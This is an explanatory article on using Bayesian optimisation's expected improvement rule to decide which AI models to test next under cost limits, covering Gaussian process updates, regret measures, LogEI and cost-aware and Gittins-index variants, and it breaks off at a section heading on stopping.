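# Choosing which AI models to test next by expected improvement: test costs, parallel devices and regret bounds

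## What is being chosen, what does it cost, and how is a poor choice measured?

Expected improvement is a rule for choosing what to test next when each test is expensive and the aim is to find the best of many options. It belongs to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that keep a probability model of every option's score and update it after each test. Jonas Mockus and colleagues proposed the rule in the 1970s. Services that select and tune machine-learning models for customers now use it. *AutoML from Service Provider's Perspective* (Yu, Karlaš and colleagues, 2018) names Google Vizier as one such system.

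An evaluator has a list of candidates, each an AI model or an AI model with fixed settings, and wants the one that scores highest on some task. Testing a candidate x takes c(x) dollars or hours and returns a score. The budget is too small to test every candidate. Each test runs on a device, which is anything that runs one test at a time. With several devices, some tests are still pending (started but not yet scored) when the evaluator has to choose another.

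### Twelve candidates and their price

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran twelve candidates on the same 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a benchmark that requires AI agents to find information on the web. All twelve used the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to a browser. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 38.8%, and cost $15.15 to test. The cheapest test was of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $2.18 and scored 2.6%. The most expensive was of Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, which cost $779.72 and scored 13.8%. The twelve tests cost $1,366.90 in total. The two settings of Claude Opus 4.1 made up 85% of that, though neither reached half of o3's score.

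A laboratory can pay $1,367 once, but the cost grows as it adds models or tasks. The whole leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, cost Kapoor and colleagues about $40,000. Using the same leaderboard's records, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) put the median cost of testing one agent across a selection of its benchmarks at roughly $800, and found that a single software-repair task cost from $0.08 to $32.00 depending on the agent. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $64 to $2,270 per pass for three frontier models on five benchmarks, and a team may want dozens of passes in one development cycle. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that overall benchmarking costs have risen even as inference costs fell, probably because people want better models, which are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. Because of these costs,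 evaluators leave gaps. By the time of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing.

Testing on more devices saves time. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single benchmark can take weeks when its tasks run one after another, and they cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines. The model calls still cost the same, so parallel tests don't help an evaluator whose limit is money.

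Yu and colleagues study a more general version of the problem, with M devices and N users. Each user has a task with its own list of candidates and its own best model; the single evaluator above is the case N = 1. Yu and colleagues assume that c(x) is known before the test, arguing that a provider can estimate it well from dataset size, hardware and past runs. This assumption is less reliable for agents, whose costs can be hard to predict from list prices. On AssistantBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $56.00 at its ordinary setting and only $16.13 with high reasoning effort.

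### A probability model of scores nobody has seen

The evaluator can afford only some of the twelve tests and must estimate the scores of the remaining candidates. A Gaussian process does this by treating the true scores f(x) of all candidates as jointly normal. It has a prior mean μ(x), which is the estimate before any test, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the assumed covariance between the scores of x and x′. The prior variance of a candidate's score is k(x, x). The evaluator can get the kernel from earlier runs on other tasks, for example.

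A test of x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is normal noise with standard deviation η. After t tests, of candidates x_1 to x_t, every candidate's score is still normal, with this posterior mean and variance:

$$\mu_t(x) = \mu(x) + \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\,(K_t + \eta^2 I)^{-1}\,(\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{m}_t)$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\,(K_t + \eta^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_t(x)$$

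The vector **y**_t holds the t observed scores and **m**_t holds the prior means of the same candidates, so their difference shows how far each score was from its prior mean. **k**_t(x) holds the covariances between x and each tested candidate, K_t is the t × t matrix of covariances among the tested candidates, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix sets the weights so that two nearly identical candidates do not count as independent evidence. The posterior standard deviation σ_t(x) measures the remaining uncertainty about x. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives these formulas with noise and a prior mean of zero. Yu and colleagues keep the prior mean and drop the noise, which means setting η = 0.

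Two of the twelve candidates are o4-mini at low and at high reasoning effort. Suppose the evaluator expects each to score 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores. These prior numbers are illustrative, but the test scores below come from the leaderboard. Each variance is then 100 and the covariance is 80. The low-effort test costs $9.22 and returns 28.1%, which is 8.1 points more than expected. If tests are exact, the estimate for the high-effort setting rises by 80/100 × 8.1, to 26.5%, and its variance drops to 100 − 80²/100 = 36, a standard deviation of 6 points. The evaluator has learned something about the high-effort setting without running its $16.39 test. The high-effort setting actually scored 23.8%.

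Noise weakens the inference. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, note that the average of B pass-or-fail tasks with success rate θ has variance θ(1 − θ)/B. For 33 tasks and a success rate near 28%, the noise standard deviation η is about 8 points. The 100 in the denominator becomes 100 + 64 = 164, so the high-effort estimate rises only to 24.0% and its standard deviation shrinks only to 7.8. The low-effort setting, which was tested, has a posterior mean of 24.9%, between the prior mean and the observed score. With zero correlation, the high-effort estimate would have stayed at 20%, with a standard deviation of 10, with or without noise. The formula for the posterior variance does not contain the observed scores, so a result of 5% would have reduced the uncertainty by the same amount.

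Whether a test counts as noisy depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Yu and colleagues assume zero noise because nobody runs the same experiment twice on a cloud platform. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants the score from this run on these 33 tasks, but 33 tasks give only a rough estimate of how well the model does on such tasks in general.

### One sequence of tests, three regrets

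Regret is the loss from not knowing the best candidate at the start. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the choice of measure strongly affects how useful a proof is to an evaluator.

Write x* for the best candidate, x_t for the candidate in test t, and x̂_T for the one the evaluator would recommend after T tests. Simple regret is the shortfall of the recommendation, and cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything that ran:

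$$r_T = f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_T), \qquad R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\big]$$

Time-integrated regret follows the clock. At each moment s it takes the gap between user i's best candidate and the best one found so far for that user, written x_i*(s), then adds this up over users and over time until hour H:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^H \big[f(x_i^*) - f(x_i^*(s))\big]\,ds$$

Suppose one evaluator with one device and $70 runs four of the twelve tests, in the order below. The scores and costs are real, but the hours are hypothetical. The calculation treats the scores as exact and uses a score of zero until the first result arrives. The best candidate, o3 at 38.8%, is not among the four.

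| Test | Score | Cost | Hours | Gap between o3 and this candidate | Best score in hand during the test | Gap between o3 and that score, × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | $14.15 | 2 | 21.4 | 0 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 28.1 | $9.22 | 1 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6 | $2.18 | 1 | 36.2 | 28.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 35.2 | $41.69 | 4 | 3.6 | 28.1 | 42.8 |
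| Total | | $67.24 | 8 | 71.9 | | 152.5 |

The evaluator recommends GPT-5, so the simple regret is 3.6 points. The cumulative regret is 71.9 points, and the time-integrated regret at hour 8 is 152.5 point-hours. If the search stops then, the time-integrated regret keeps growing by 3.6 point-hours every hour.

Gemini 2.0 Flash contributes half of the cumulative regret because it is a weak model, but it adds little to the time-integrated regret because its test took only an hour. GPT-5 is a good model, so it adds almost nothing to the cumulative regret. It adds much more to the time-integrated regret, because the evaluator spent the four hours of its test with a best model so far that scored 28.1%.

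The literature uses "cumulative regret" for two different quantities. Both add up regret relative to the best model, but Yu and colleagues integrate it over time, while Srinivas and colleagues, and most authors after them, sum it over tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, point out that one earlier analysis of expected improvement used yet another definition. Bounds on different quantities can't be compared to see which is tighter, because the units differ and there is no general way to convert between them. If the evaluator could afford to run all twelve tests once each, the regret summed over tests would be 258.0 points in any order. The time-integrated regret would depend heavily on the order, and would stop growing as soon as o3 returned its score.

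### Which regret an evaluator should care about

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses two examples to distinguish cumulative regret from simple regret. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are ill and each patient on a worse treatment is a loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream tests first and sells later, so only the product it finally sells matters. Model evaluation is mostly like the cosmetics case because testing a weak model wastes money but does no other harm, so simple regret is the natural measure.

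Since tests differ in price, it makes sense to measure simple regret against money spent rather than the number of tests. Xie and colleagues do this with R(C), the expected shortfall of whatever the evaluator would recommend after spending C. In the example, o3 costs $15.15 and GPT-5 costs $41.69, so picking o3 for the fourth test would have brought simple regret to zero for a total of $40.70. Time-integrated regret suits a service whose customers already use the best model found so far while the search continues, which is the situation Yu and colleagues have in mind.

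If the final choice is the best candidate tested, a small cumulative regret limits how poor that choice can be. As Srinivas and colleagues observe, the best candidate tested is no further from the optimum than the average one. In the example, the average gap is 71.9/4, or 18.0 points, and the best tested candidate is 3.6 points short, so the limit is rather loose. With noisy results, it is also harder to identify which tested candidate was the best.

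Minimizing cumulative regret can even make simple regret worse. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for independent candidates that the evaluator can test repeatedly, with each test giving a pass or a fail. Suppose a strategy guarantees that expected cumulative regret after n tests grows no faster than some function ε(n). Then for any three or more candidates with distinct success rates below 1, some ordering of them makes the expected simple regret at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up and D is a constant. Cumulative regret can grow no slower than logarithmically, and at that rate simple regret falls no faster than a power of n, whereas testing every candidate equally often makes it fall exponentially. A strategy with low cumulative regret almost stops testing candidates that look weak, so if the best one has an unlucky start, the strategy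 may take a long time to correct the mistake.

This theorem is about the long run. The same paper shows that when the number of tests n is small or moderate, strategies built for cumulative regret can still give the better final recommendation, and an evaluator with money for four tests is well within that range. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (Wüthrich, Schölkopf and Krause, 2021) studies the case where there are far too many candidates to find the best one within the budget. It bounds the simple regret of rules closely related to expected improvement and shows that they can still secure, for instance, a certain fraction of the best score.

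### No-regret and information gain

Most of the proofs nevertheless concern cumulative regret, and they usually aim to show that a rule is "no-regret", meaning that the average regret per test, R_T/T, goes to zero as the number of tests T grows, although the total may keep increasing. This means little for twelve candidates with one exact test each, because T never exceeds 12. It makes sense when the list is very long or when noise gives a reason to repeat tests.

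How quickly the average can fall depends on how much there is to learn. The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the most that T noisy tests can reveal about the scores:

$$\gamma_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{|A|=T}\,\log\det\!\big(I + K_A/\eta^2\big)$$

Here A is a choice of T tests and K_A is the matrix of prior covariances among the candidates in it. For a given A, half the log-determinant is the mutual information between the true scores and the noisy results, which is how much the results are expected to reduce uncertainty (entropy) about the scores. For the two o4-mini settings, with variance 100, covariance 80 and η = 8, one test yields 0.47 units (natural logarithms) and both together yield 0.81. If the two scores were unrelated, the total would be 0.94. Testing one candidate also gives information about similar ones, so γ_T grows more slowly when candidates are similar, by an amount that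 depends on the kernel. Yu and colleagues could not use this quantity, because with η = 0 it is infinite.

### What the proofs assume about the scores

A guarantee also needs an assumption about where the true scores come from, and two are common. The Bayesian assumption is that the scores are a random draw from the Gaussian process with the kernel the evaluator is using. The guarantee is then a probabilistic statement about such draws, and it may not hold for a particular list of models. The frequentist assumption is that the scores are a fixed function, and the evaluator knows only that its norm is at most some number B. The guarantee then holds for every function within that limit, and the only randomness is in the noise and the rule.

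The norm is that of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and it measures how badly a set of scores fits the assumed similarities. On a finite list with an invertible covariance matrix K, its square is **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**, where **f** lists the scores as deviations from the prior mean. For the two o4-mini settings, the norm is 0.85 if both score 8.1 points above the prior mean. If one scores 8.1 above and the other 8.1 below, it is 2.56, three times as large, because a correlation of 0.8 makes such a split implausible.

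Srinivas and colleagues proved both kinds of bound and stress that neither covers the other. On a continuous range of candidates, a random Bayesian draw from the process is almost surely too rough to have a finite norm, so it violates the frequentist assumption. On a finite list like the twelve above, every set of scores has a finite norm, so this conflict disappears, but it is still unclear whether anyone can name a believable B in practice.

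The regret bound depends on whether the analysis makes the Bayesian or the frequentist assumption. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives bounds for a well-known rule that tests the candidate with the highest posterior mean plus a multiple of its posterior standard deviation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rule's cumulative regret is at most of order √(Tγ_T) under the Bayesian assumption and γ_T√T under the frequentist one, which is worse by a factor of √γ_T. The extra factor comes from the multiple of the standard deviation. In the proofs by Srinivas and colleagues, the square of that multiple grows only logarithmically with the number of tests under the Bayesian assumption, but in proportion to γ_T, ignoring logarithmic factors, under the frequentist one. Wang and colleagues make the Bayesian assumption when they analyse expected improvement.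 Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, compute the posterior from the same formulas but prove their bounds for a fixed function of bounded norm.

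## How does expected improvement decide which model to test next?

Expected improvement (EI) combines each untested candidate's posterior mean μ and posterior standard deviation σ into a single number. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest EI, updates the posterior and recalculates EI for the remaining candidates.

Suppose for now that every test costs the same and returns the exact score. The incumbent, a, is then the best score so far. If costs differ, expected improvement (EI) is usually divided by the cost of the test, c(x). If scores are noisy, there are several ways to define the incumbent.

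### The formula

Let X be a candidate's unknown score and a the incumbent's score. If X is higher than a, the evaluator gains X − a. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps the incumbent and gains nothing. The improvement is therefore max(X − a, 0), and expected improvement (EI) is its average under the posterior.

To calculate it, write X = μ + σY, where Y is a standard normal variable, and let z = (μ − a)/σ. This z is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's mean exceeds the incumbent, and it is negative if the mean falls short. The improvement is positive only when Y is above −z, so

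$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-a,\,0)\big] = \sigma\int_{-z}^{\infty}(y+z)\,\varphi(y)\,dy$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral has two parts. The area under φ to the right of −z is Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, so the part with z gives zΦ(z). The part with y gives φ(z), because yφ(y) is the derivative of −φ(y). Together:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \sigma\,\tau(z), \qquad \tau(z) = z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu-a}{\sigma}$$

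Yu and colleagues derive the same formula using the fact that the derivative of τ is Φ. If σ = 0, EI is max(μ − a, 0), which is zero for any candidate already tested. Before the first test there is no incumbent, so Yu and colleagues start each user with the candidate with the highest prior mean.

### Three candidates at equal cost

Take an incumbent of 0.80 and three untested candidates:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of beating 0.80 | Average gain if it does | EI |
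|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1 | 84% | 0.026 | 0.0217 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 40% | 0.057 | 0.0229 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1 | 16% | 0.053 | 0.0083 |

B goes first, although A has the higher mean and is twice as likely to beat the incumbent. A's gain would probably be small, whereas B's could be large, and any result below the incumbent counts as zero improvement, however bad it is. C is the most uncertain of the three, but its mean is too low for that uncertainty to put it first.

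EI rises with the mean at rate Φ(z) and with the standard deviation at rate φ(z), and both rates are always positive. For A, an extra 0.01 on the mean adds 0.0084 to EI, while an extra 0.01 on the standard deviation adds 0.0024. For B, the two increases add about the same amount. For C, the increase in standard deviation adds more, because C can win only if its estimate is badly wrong. The evaluator doesn't have to set a weight for exploring uncertain candidates, because the formula already contains one. A rule based only on the mean would not explore, and *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) shows how such a rule can get stuck at a local optimum.

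The choice between A and B is close and depends on the standard deviations being right. If B's were 0.07 instead of 0.08, its EI would be 0.0191 and A would be tested first. Jones and colleagues therefore check the model before using it, by predicting each tested point from all the others and seeing whether the true value lies within three standard errors of the prediction. This check is weak with only a handful of scores, so the standard deviations have to rely mostly on a kernel estimated from earlier tasks.

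Suppose that C's score arrives before the evaluator has tested B, and that it is exactly 0.75. This is below the incumbent's score but 0.05 higher than expected. If the correlation between B and C is 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.004. B's mean rises by 0.004/0.01 × 0.05 = 0.02, to 0.80. Its variance falls from 0.0064 to 0.0048, which gives a standard deviation of 0.069. B's mean now equals the incumbent's score, so z is 0 and EI is 0.069 × φ(0), or about 0.028. B's lead over A in EI has grown, even though B's score is now less uncertain.

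If C had scored exactly 0.70, B's mean would have stayed at 0.78, but its standard deviation would still have fallen to 0.069, reducing B's EI to 0.0188. A would then have been tested before B, assuming A's score is unrelated to C's. For B to stay ahead, C has to score at least 0.718.

### Where the rule comes from

The tutorial *Thinking inside the box* (2022) gives the usual history, in which Mockus proposed EI in 1975 and Jones, Schonlau and Welch popularised it in 1998. Garnett's textbook *Bayesian Optimization* (2023) disputes that EI began with Mockus. Garnett went back to the Soviet literature and found that Šaltenis had introduced EI in 1971, with an explicit formula and experiments on a Soviet mainframe, and that Mockus knew and cited this work. According to Garnett, Mockus proposed a different rule, now called the knowledge gradient, which allows the final recommendation to be an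 untested candidate. The rules coincide for two simple models that were popular at the time, which probably added to the confusion.

Jones and colleagues were interested in computer simulations, such as a car crash model that takes twenty hours to run. Such a simulation returns the same answer each time, so their version of the rule assumes no noise. They credit the idea of expected improvement to a 1978 paper by Mockus and colleagues.

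### Looking one step ahead

EI is the best possible rule if the next test is the last one and the evaluator must then recommend a tested candidate. If more tests will follow, EI omits the value of learning about other candidates. For example, C's EI of 0.0083 reflects only the chance that C itself beats 0.80, not what C's score would reveal about B.

The ideal rule would consider every possible sequence of future tests and results, but Garnett notes that the cost of computing it grows exponentially with the number of tests left. A cheaper compromise is to look two steps ahead:

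$$\mathrm{EI}_2(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{EI}(x' \mid \text{score of } x)\Big]$$

The second term is the average value of the best follow-up test once the score of x is known. For the three candidates, with B and C correlated at 0.5 and A unrelated to both, EI₂ is 0.0376 for A, 0.0385 for B and 0.0324 for C. C is now worth 84% as much as B, up from about a third when looking only one step ahead. Most of that change comes from B still being available after a test of C, but some comes from what C's score reveals about B. If the two were unrelated, C's value would be 0.0293. B still has the highest value, so the one-step rule would also have chosen it.

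Expected improvement (EI) plans only one test ahead, which can slow its search. In Garnett's running example, a function of one variable with several peaks, EI made its first ten tests around the best peak known at the start and found the true optimum on test 19. The two-step version explored more and found it on test 15. This is only one example, and Garnett reports that one-step rules have done impressively well in a wide range of settings. Harold Kushner gave another argument for such rules in 1964. The optimal rule is optimal only if the probability model is right, and a rule that plans less far ahead relies less on the model.

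Looking only one step ahead can also make a search stop too early. Jones and colleagues ended a search when the largest EI fell below 1% of the best value found. On four standard test functions this took between 28 and 84 evaluations, but two of the searches stopped too early, with true errors of 1.7% and 1.9%. In the worse case, getting within 1% would have taken 121 evaluations instead of 84. Jones and colleagues explain that EI measures the gain from one more test, which is less than the gain from all the tests that could still follow. They add that the standard errors were slightly too small, because the formula treats the estimated correlations as if they were known exactly. Requiring the 1% criterion to hold twice in a row reduced the two errors to 0.5% and 0.6%.

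### Two rival rules

Many regret bounds concern two other rules, neither of which needs an incumbent. The upper confidence bound rule picks the candidate with the highest μ + βσ, where β is a positive number the user chooses. Garnett describes this rule as optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the example, it picks A if β is below 0.67, B if β is between 0.67 and 4, and C if β is above 4. Thompson sampling draws one random set of scores for all candidates from the posterior and tests the candidate with the highest score in that draw. It therefore picks each candidate with the probability that the candidate is the best, and this randomness makes it explore.

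### Why software works with the logarithm

EI is mathematically positive for any candidate whose score is still uncertain, but a computer can calculate it as exactly zero. For example, if the incumbent is 0.80 and a candidate has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.005, its z is −40 and τ(−40) is about e⁻⁸⁰⁸. That is smaller than the smallest positive number double-precision arithmetic can hold, so the computer rounds it to zero.

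This hardly matters with twelve candidates, because the evaluator computes EI for each and takes the largest, and a candidate that far behind would not have been chosen anyway. It matters when the candidates form a continuous range, such as all possible values of several training settings. The software then has to search for the maximum of EI, usually by starting from many random points and moving in the direction that increases EI. Where EI and its slope are both zero, the search has no direction to follow. Jones and colleagues noticed these large flat areas in 1998 and used a slower search method that could guarantee finding the maximum.

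Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, found the problem in every implementation they knew of. They also proved that it tends to get worse as a search succeeds. As the incumbent approaches the true optimum and uncertainty shrinks, z becomes very negative for most starting points, and the climb from random starts degenerates into random search. Their remedy, LogEI, is to compute the logarithm directly:

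$$\log \mathrm{EI}(x) = \log \tau(z) + \log \sigma, \qquad \log\tau(z) \approx -\tfrac{z^2}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - 2\log|z| \ \text{ for very negative } z$$

For z = −40, the approximation gives −808.3, an ordinary number, and has a usable slope. Their code uses more exact expressions where z is closer to zero. The logarithm increases with its argument, so the candidate with the largest log EI also has the largest EI. The rule is therefore unchanged, and any difference in results comes from how well the software carries it out.

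Ament and colleagues report that LogEI and its variants did substantially better than the ordinary versions across a broad range of benchmarks, and matched or beat more recent rules. This casts doubt on some older comparisons in which EI did worse than other rules, since its poor results may have come partly from a failure to maximise it. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) points out that LogEI could help by avoiding the rounding to zero or by changing the shape of the function that the software maximises, and sets up separate versions of EI to distinguish the two effects.

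Log EI is now common in practice. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) lists two widely used software packages, BoTorch and Optuna, that maximise it. The paper also warns that a third, SMAC3, uses the name "logEI" for ordinary EI under a model fitted to the logarithms of the scores. This is a different model of the candidates and can lead to different choices. In drug design, *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) uses log EI throughout, explaining that improvements become very small late in a search, when the model is already well trained.

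## What changes when some tests cost more than others?

Suppose testing A takes 1 hour, B takes 4 hours and C takes 15 minutes. The evaluator could run sixteen tests as short as C's in the time B needs, so comparing the three by EI alone no longer makes sense. The usual remedy is to divide EI by the cost of the test and pick the candidate with the highest ratio, EI(x)/c(x). Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) proposed this rule as "expected improvement per second" in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* and noted that the cost could also be money.

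EI per hour is 0.022 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.033 for C. This moves C from last place to first and B from first to last. C has only a 16% chance of beating the incumbent, but testing it takes very little time.

Snoek and colleagues tried EI per second on a model that finds recurring patterns in DNA sequences, with 1,400 possible combinations of three settings. Plain EI needed fewer tests, but EI per second found better settings in less time. One of the three settings was how precisely the training had to converge, and EI per second learned to use a loose, quick value for it while exploring the other two.

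### How the ratio fails under a fixed budget

An evaluator has 10 hours left and an incumbent of 0.80. Forty candidates each have a mean of 0.779 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and each takes 15 minutes to test. Another candidate has a mean of 0.85 and the same standard deviation, but takes 10 hours to test. All the scores are unrelated.

The strong candidate's EI is 0.050, which is 33 times that of each quick-to-test candidate, but its test takes 40 times as long. EI per hour is therefore 0.0061 for each quick candidate and 0.0050 for the strong one, so the evaluator tests a quick one first. That leaves 9.75 hours, which is too little time to test the strong candidate, so the evaluator can test only quick ones from then on. The best of the forty will score about 0.82 on average, whereas testing the strong candidate would have given 0.85 on average.

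The ratio was wrong here because gains don't add up. The evaluator keeps only the best model, so once one cheap candidate has scored 0.82, another that scores 0.81 adds nothing. If gains did add up, the ratio would have been right, since forty tests with an EI of about 0.0015 each would total 0.061, which is more than 0.050. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, contrast this with the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Values do add up there, and picking items by value per unit of weight secures at least half of the best possible total, provided the packer may instead take only the single most valuable item.

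Astudillo and colleagues prove that in model selection the loss has no such limit. In their example the incumbent and all the means are zero, and the budget is slightly more than 1, say 1.1. One candidate has a standard deviation of 1, and its test uses the whole budget. Many others each have a small standard deviation ε and cost ε to test. EI is 0.4 times the standard deviation for every candidate, so the others have a slightly higher ratio of EI to cost, and the rule spends the whole budget on them. The first candidate would have improved on the incumbent by 0.40 on average, while testing N of the others improves on it by at most ε√(2 ln(N + 1)) on average. For ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.031, a thirteenth as much, and for ε = 0.001 it is less than a hundredth.

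Plain EI can do just as badly. If the cheap candidates have a standard deviation of 0.99 and still cost 0.01 each, plain EI picks the expensive one and gains 0.40, while 110 cheap tests would gain about 2.5.

These examples are extreme because a single test uses up the budget, but the ratio also does badly on some ordinary problems. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Perrone and colleagues (2020) tuned five kinds of machine-learning model on four datasets each, and EI per unit cost did worse than plain EI on nine of the twenty problems. In one of them, the best setting was among the most expensive, and EI per unit cost kept choosing cheap ones. Lee and colleagues argue that dividing by cost is likely to do well only if the best candidate is fairly cheap, which nobody knows beforehand. On the leaderboard described earlier, the best candidate, o3, was cheap to test, at about a fiftieth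 of the cost of the most expensive test.

### Repairs that take the budget into account

Lee and colleagues let cost count for less as the budget runs out. They pick the candidate with the highest

$$\frac{\mathrm{EI}(x)}{c(x)^{\alpha}}$$

where α is the share of the budget that is still left after an initial round of tests. The rule starts as EI per unit cost (α = 1) and ends as plain EI (α = 0), so expensive tests tend to come late. If the estimates for A, B and C stayed as they are, C would come first while more than 69% of the budget was left, and then A. B would come first only in the last 4%, and a four-hour test fits into that only if the whole budget was about 100 hours or more.

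This doesn't help with the forty cheap candidates. Since α starts at 1, the evaluator still tests a cheap candidate first, and the remaining budget is then too small to test the strong candidate.

Lee and colleagues' full method also spends the first eighth of the budget on cheap tests, spread widely over the possible settings. Running one test at a time, it gave the best result on 16 of the 20 problems. On average it matched the next-best rule with 32.5% of the budget left, though individual problems ranged from a saving of 74% to a loss of 18%. When Lee and colleagues tested the method's components separately on one of the problems, the initial tests contributed more than the fading exponent.

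Astudillo and colleagues instead plan several tests ahead and count an improvement only if the tests that lead to it fit into the budget. With one step of planning, a candidate's value is its EI times the probability that the evaluator can afford the test. Planning further ahead adds the value of the best affordable follow-up, as in the two-step formula above. With two steps, the strong candidate is worth 0.050, all from its own test because no money remains for a second. A cheap candidate is worth about 0.003, so the evaluator tests the strong one.

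The calculation takes too much computing beyond a few steps, so Astudillo and colleagues stop at four. Because four tests may use only a small part of the budget, they first simulate four tests with the fading-exponent rule and use the total cost as a temporary budget. This shortcut can bring back the original mistake. If all four simulated tests are short and take one hour in total, the temporary budget is one hour, and the calculation gives the ten-hour candidate no value.

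Across eight problems, the four-step rule generally did better than plain EI, EI per unit cost and the fading version. It took 1.5 to 7 minutes to choose each test, compared with less than half a minute for the simpler rules, but the extra time matters little if a test takes hours. However, in later tests on random functions of sixteen variables, reported in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, the logarithmic version of EI per unit cost clearly beat the multi-step rule.

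### Putting a price on cost

Multiplying every test's cost by the same number doesn't change how EI per unit cost ranks the tests. The ranking therefore can't show that none of the remaining tests is worth running. To decide that, the evaluator has to set λ, the minimum expected improvement that justifies one unit of cost. At λ = 0.01 per hour, a one-hour test is worth running only if its expected improvement is at least 0.01.

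The economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind in 1979. In the Pandora's box problem, each closed box holds an unknown reward and has a price for opening it. The player opens boxes one at a time, stops at any point and keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman's solution gives each box a number, now known as its Gittins index. For a candidate x, the index is the g that solves

$$\mathrm{EI}(x;\,g) = \lambda\,c(x)$$

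where EI(x; g) is the expected improvement of x over an incumbent of g. If the evaluator already had a model that scored g, testing x would be exactly worth its price. EI falls as the incumbent rises, so there is only one solution, and a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest index, and stops when the incumbent is at least as high as every remaining index.

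| Candidate | Hours | EI | EI per hour | Index at λ = 0.01 | Index at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0217 | 0.022 | 0.816 | 0.845 |
| B | 4 | 0.0229 | 0.006 | 0.765 | 0.880 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 0.857 | 0.943 |

At λ = 0.01, the evaluator tests C first, then A if C scores below 0.816. B is not worth testing against an incumbent of 0.80, because the time penalty for its four-hour test is 0.04 and its EI is only 0.0229. At λ = 0.001, the time penalty is small enough that B ranks above A. Ranking by EI per hour gives the order C, A, B at either value of λ.

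When λ is very small, the index is close to

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sigma}{\lambda\,c(x)}}$$

This resembles the upper confidence bound rule, but λ and the cost of the test now determine the multiple of the standard deviation.

Weitzman proved that no strategy achieves a higher average for the best score found minus λ times the total cost. The proof assumes that tests are exact, that the scores are independent and that the evaluator knows each score's probability distribution. It works because replacing a closed box with an open one that contains g does not change the best strategy. Each candidate then has a single value that the evaluator can compare with the others and with the incumbent.

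*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* extends this to a budget that the evaluator has to meet only on average. The index rule is then optimal for some value of λ, and a smaller budget requires a higher λ. In the example with forty quick-to-test candidates, λ = 0.001 gives the strong candidate an index of 0.846 and the quick ones 0.816, so the evaluator tests the strong one first. If λ is too high, the evaluator may leave the whole budget unused. At λ = 0.01, every index is below 0.80, so the evaluator tests nothing in the 10 hours available.

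AI models are rarely independent, so the evaluator recalculates the indices from the posterior after each test. If B and C have a correlation of 0.5 and C scores 0.75, B's index rises from 0.765 to 0.778, which is still too low. The rule is no longer optimal when candidates are correlated, because each candidate's index leaves out what testing that candidate would reveal about the others.

The index still did well in most of the paper's experiments, and its advantage was largest on problems with many variables and several peaks. On a robot-pushing task, though, the EI rules did best and the index with a fixed λ did poorly. A variant that starts with a high λ and halves it whenever the stopping condition is met came second on that task and depends less on the initial choice of λ.

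### When to stop

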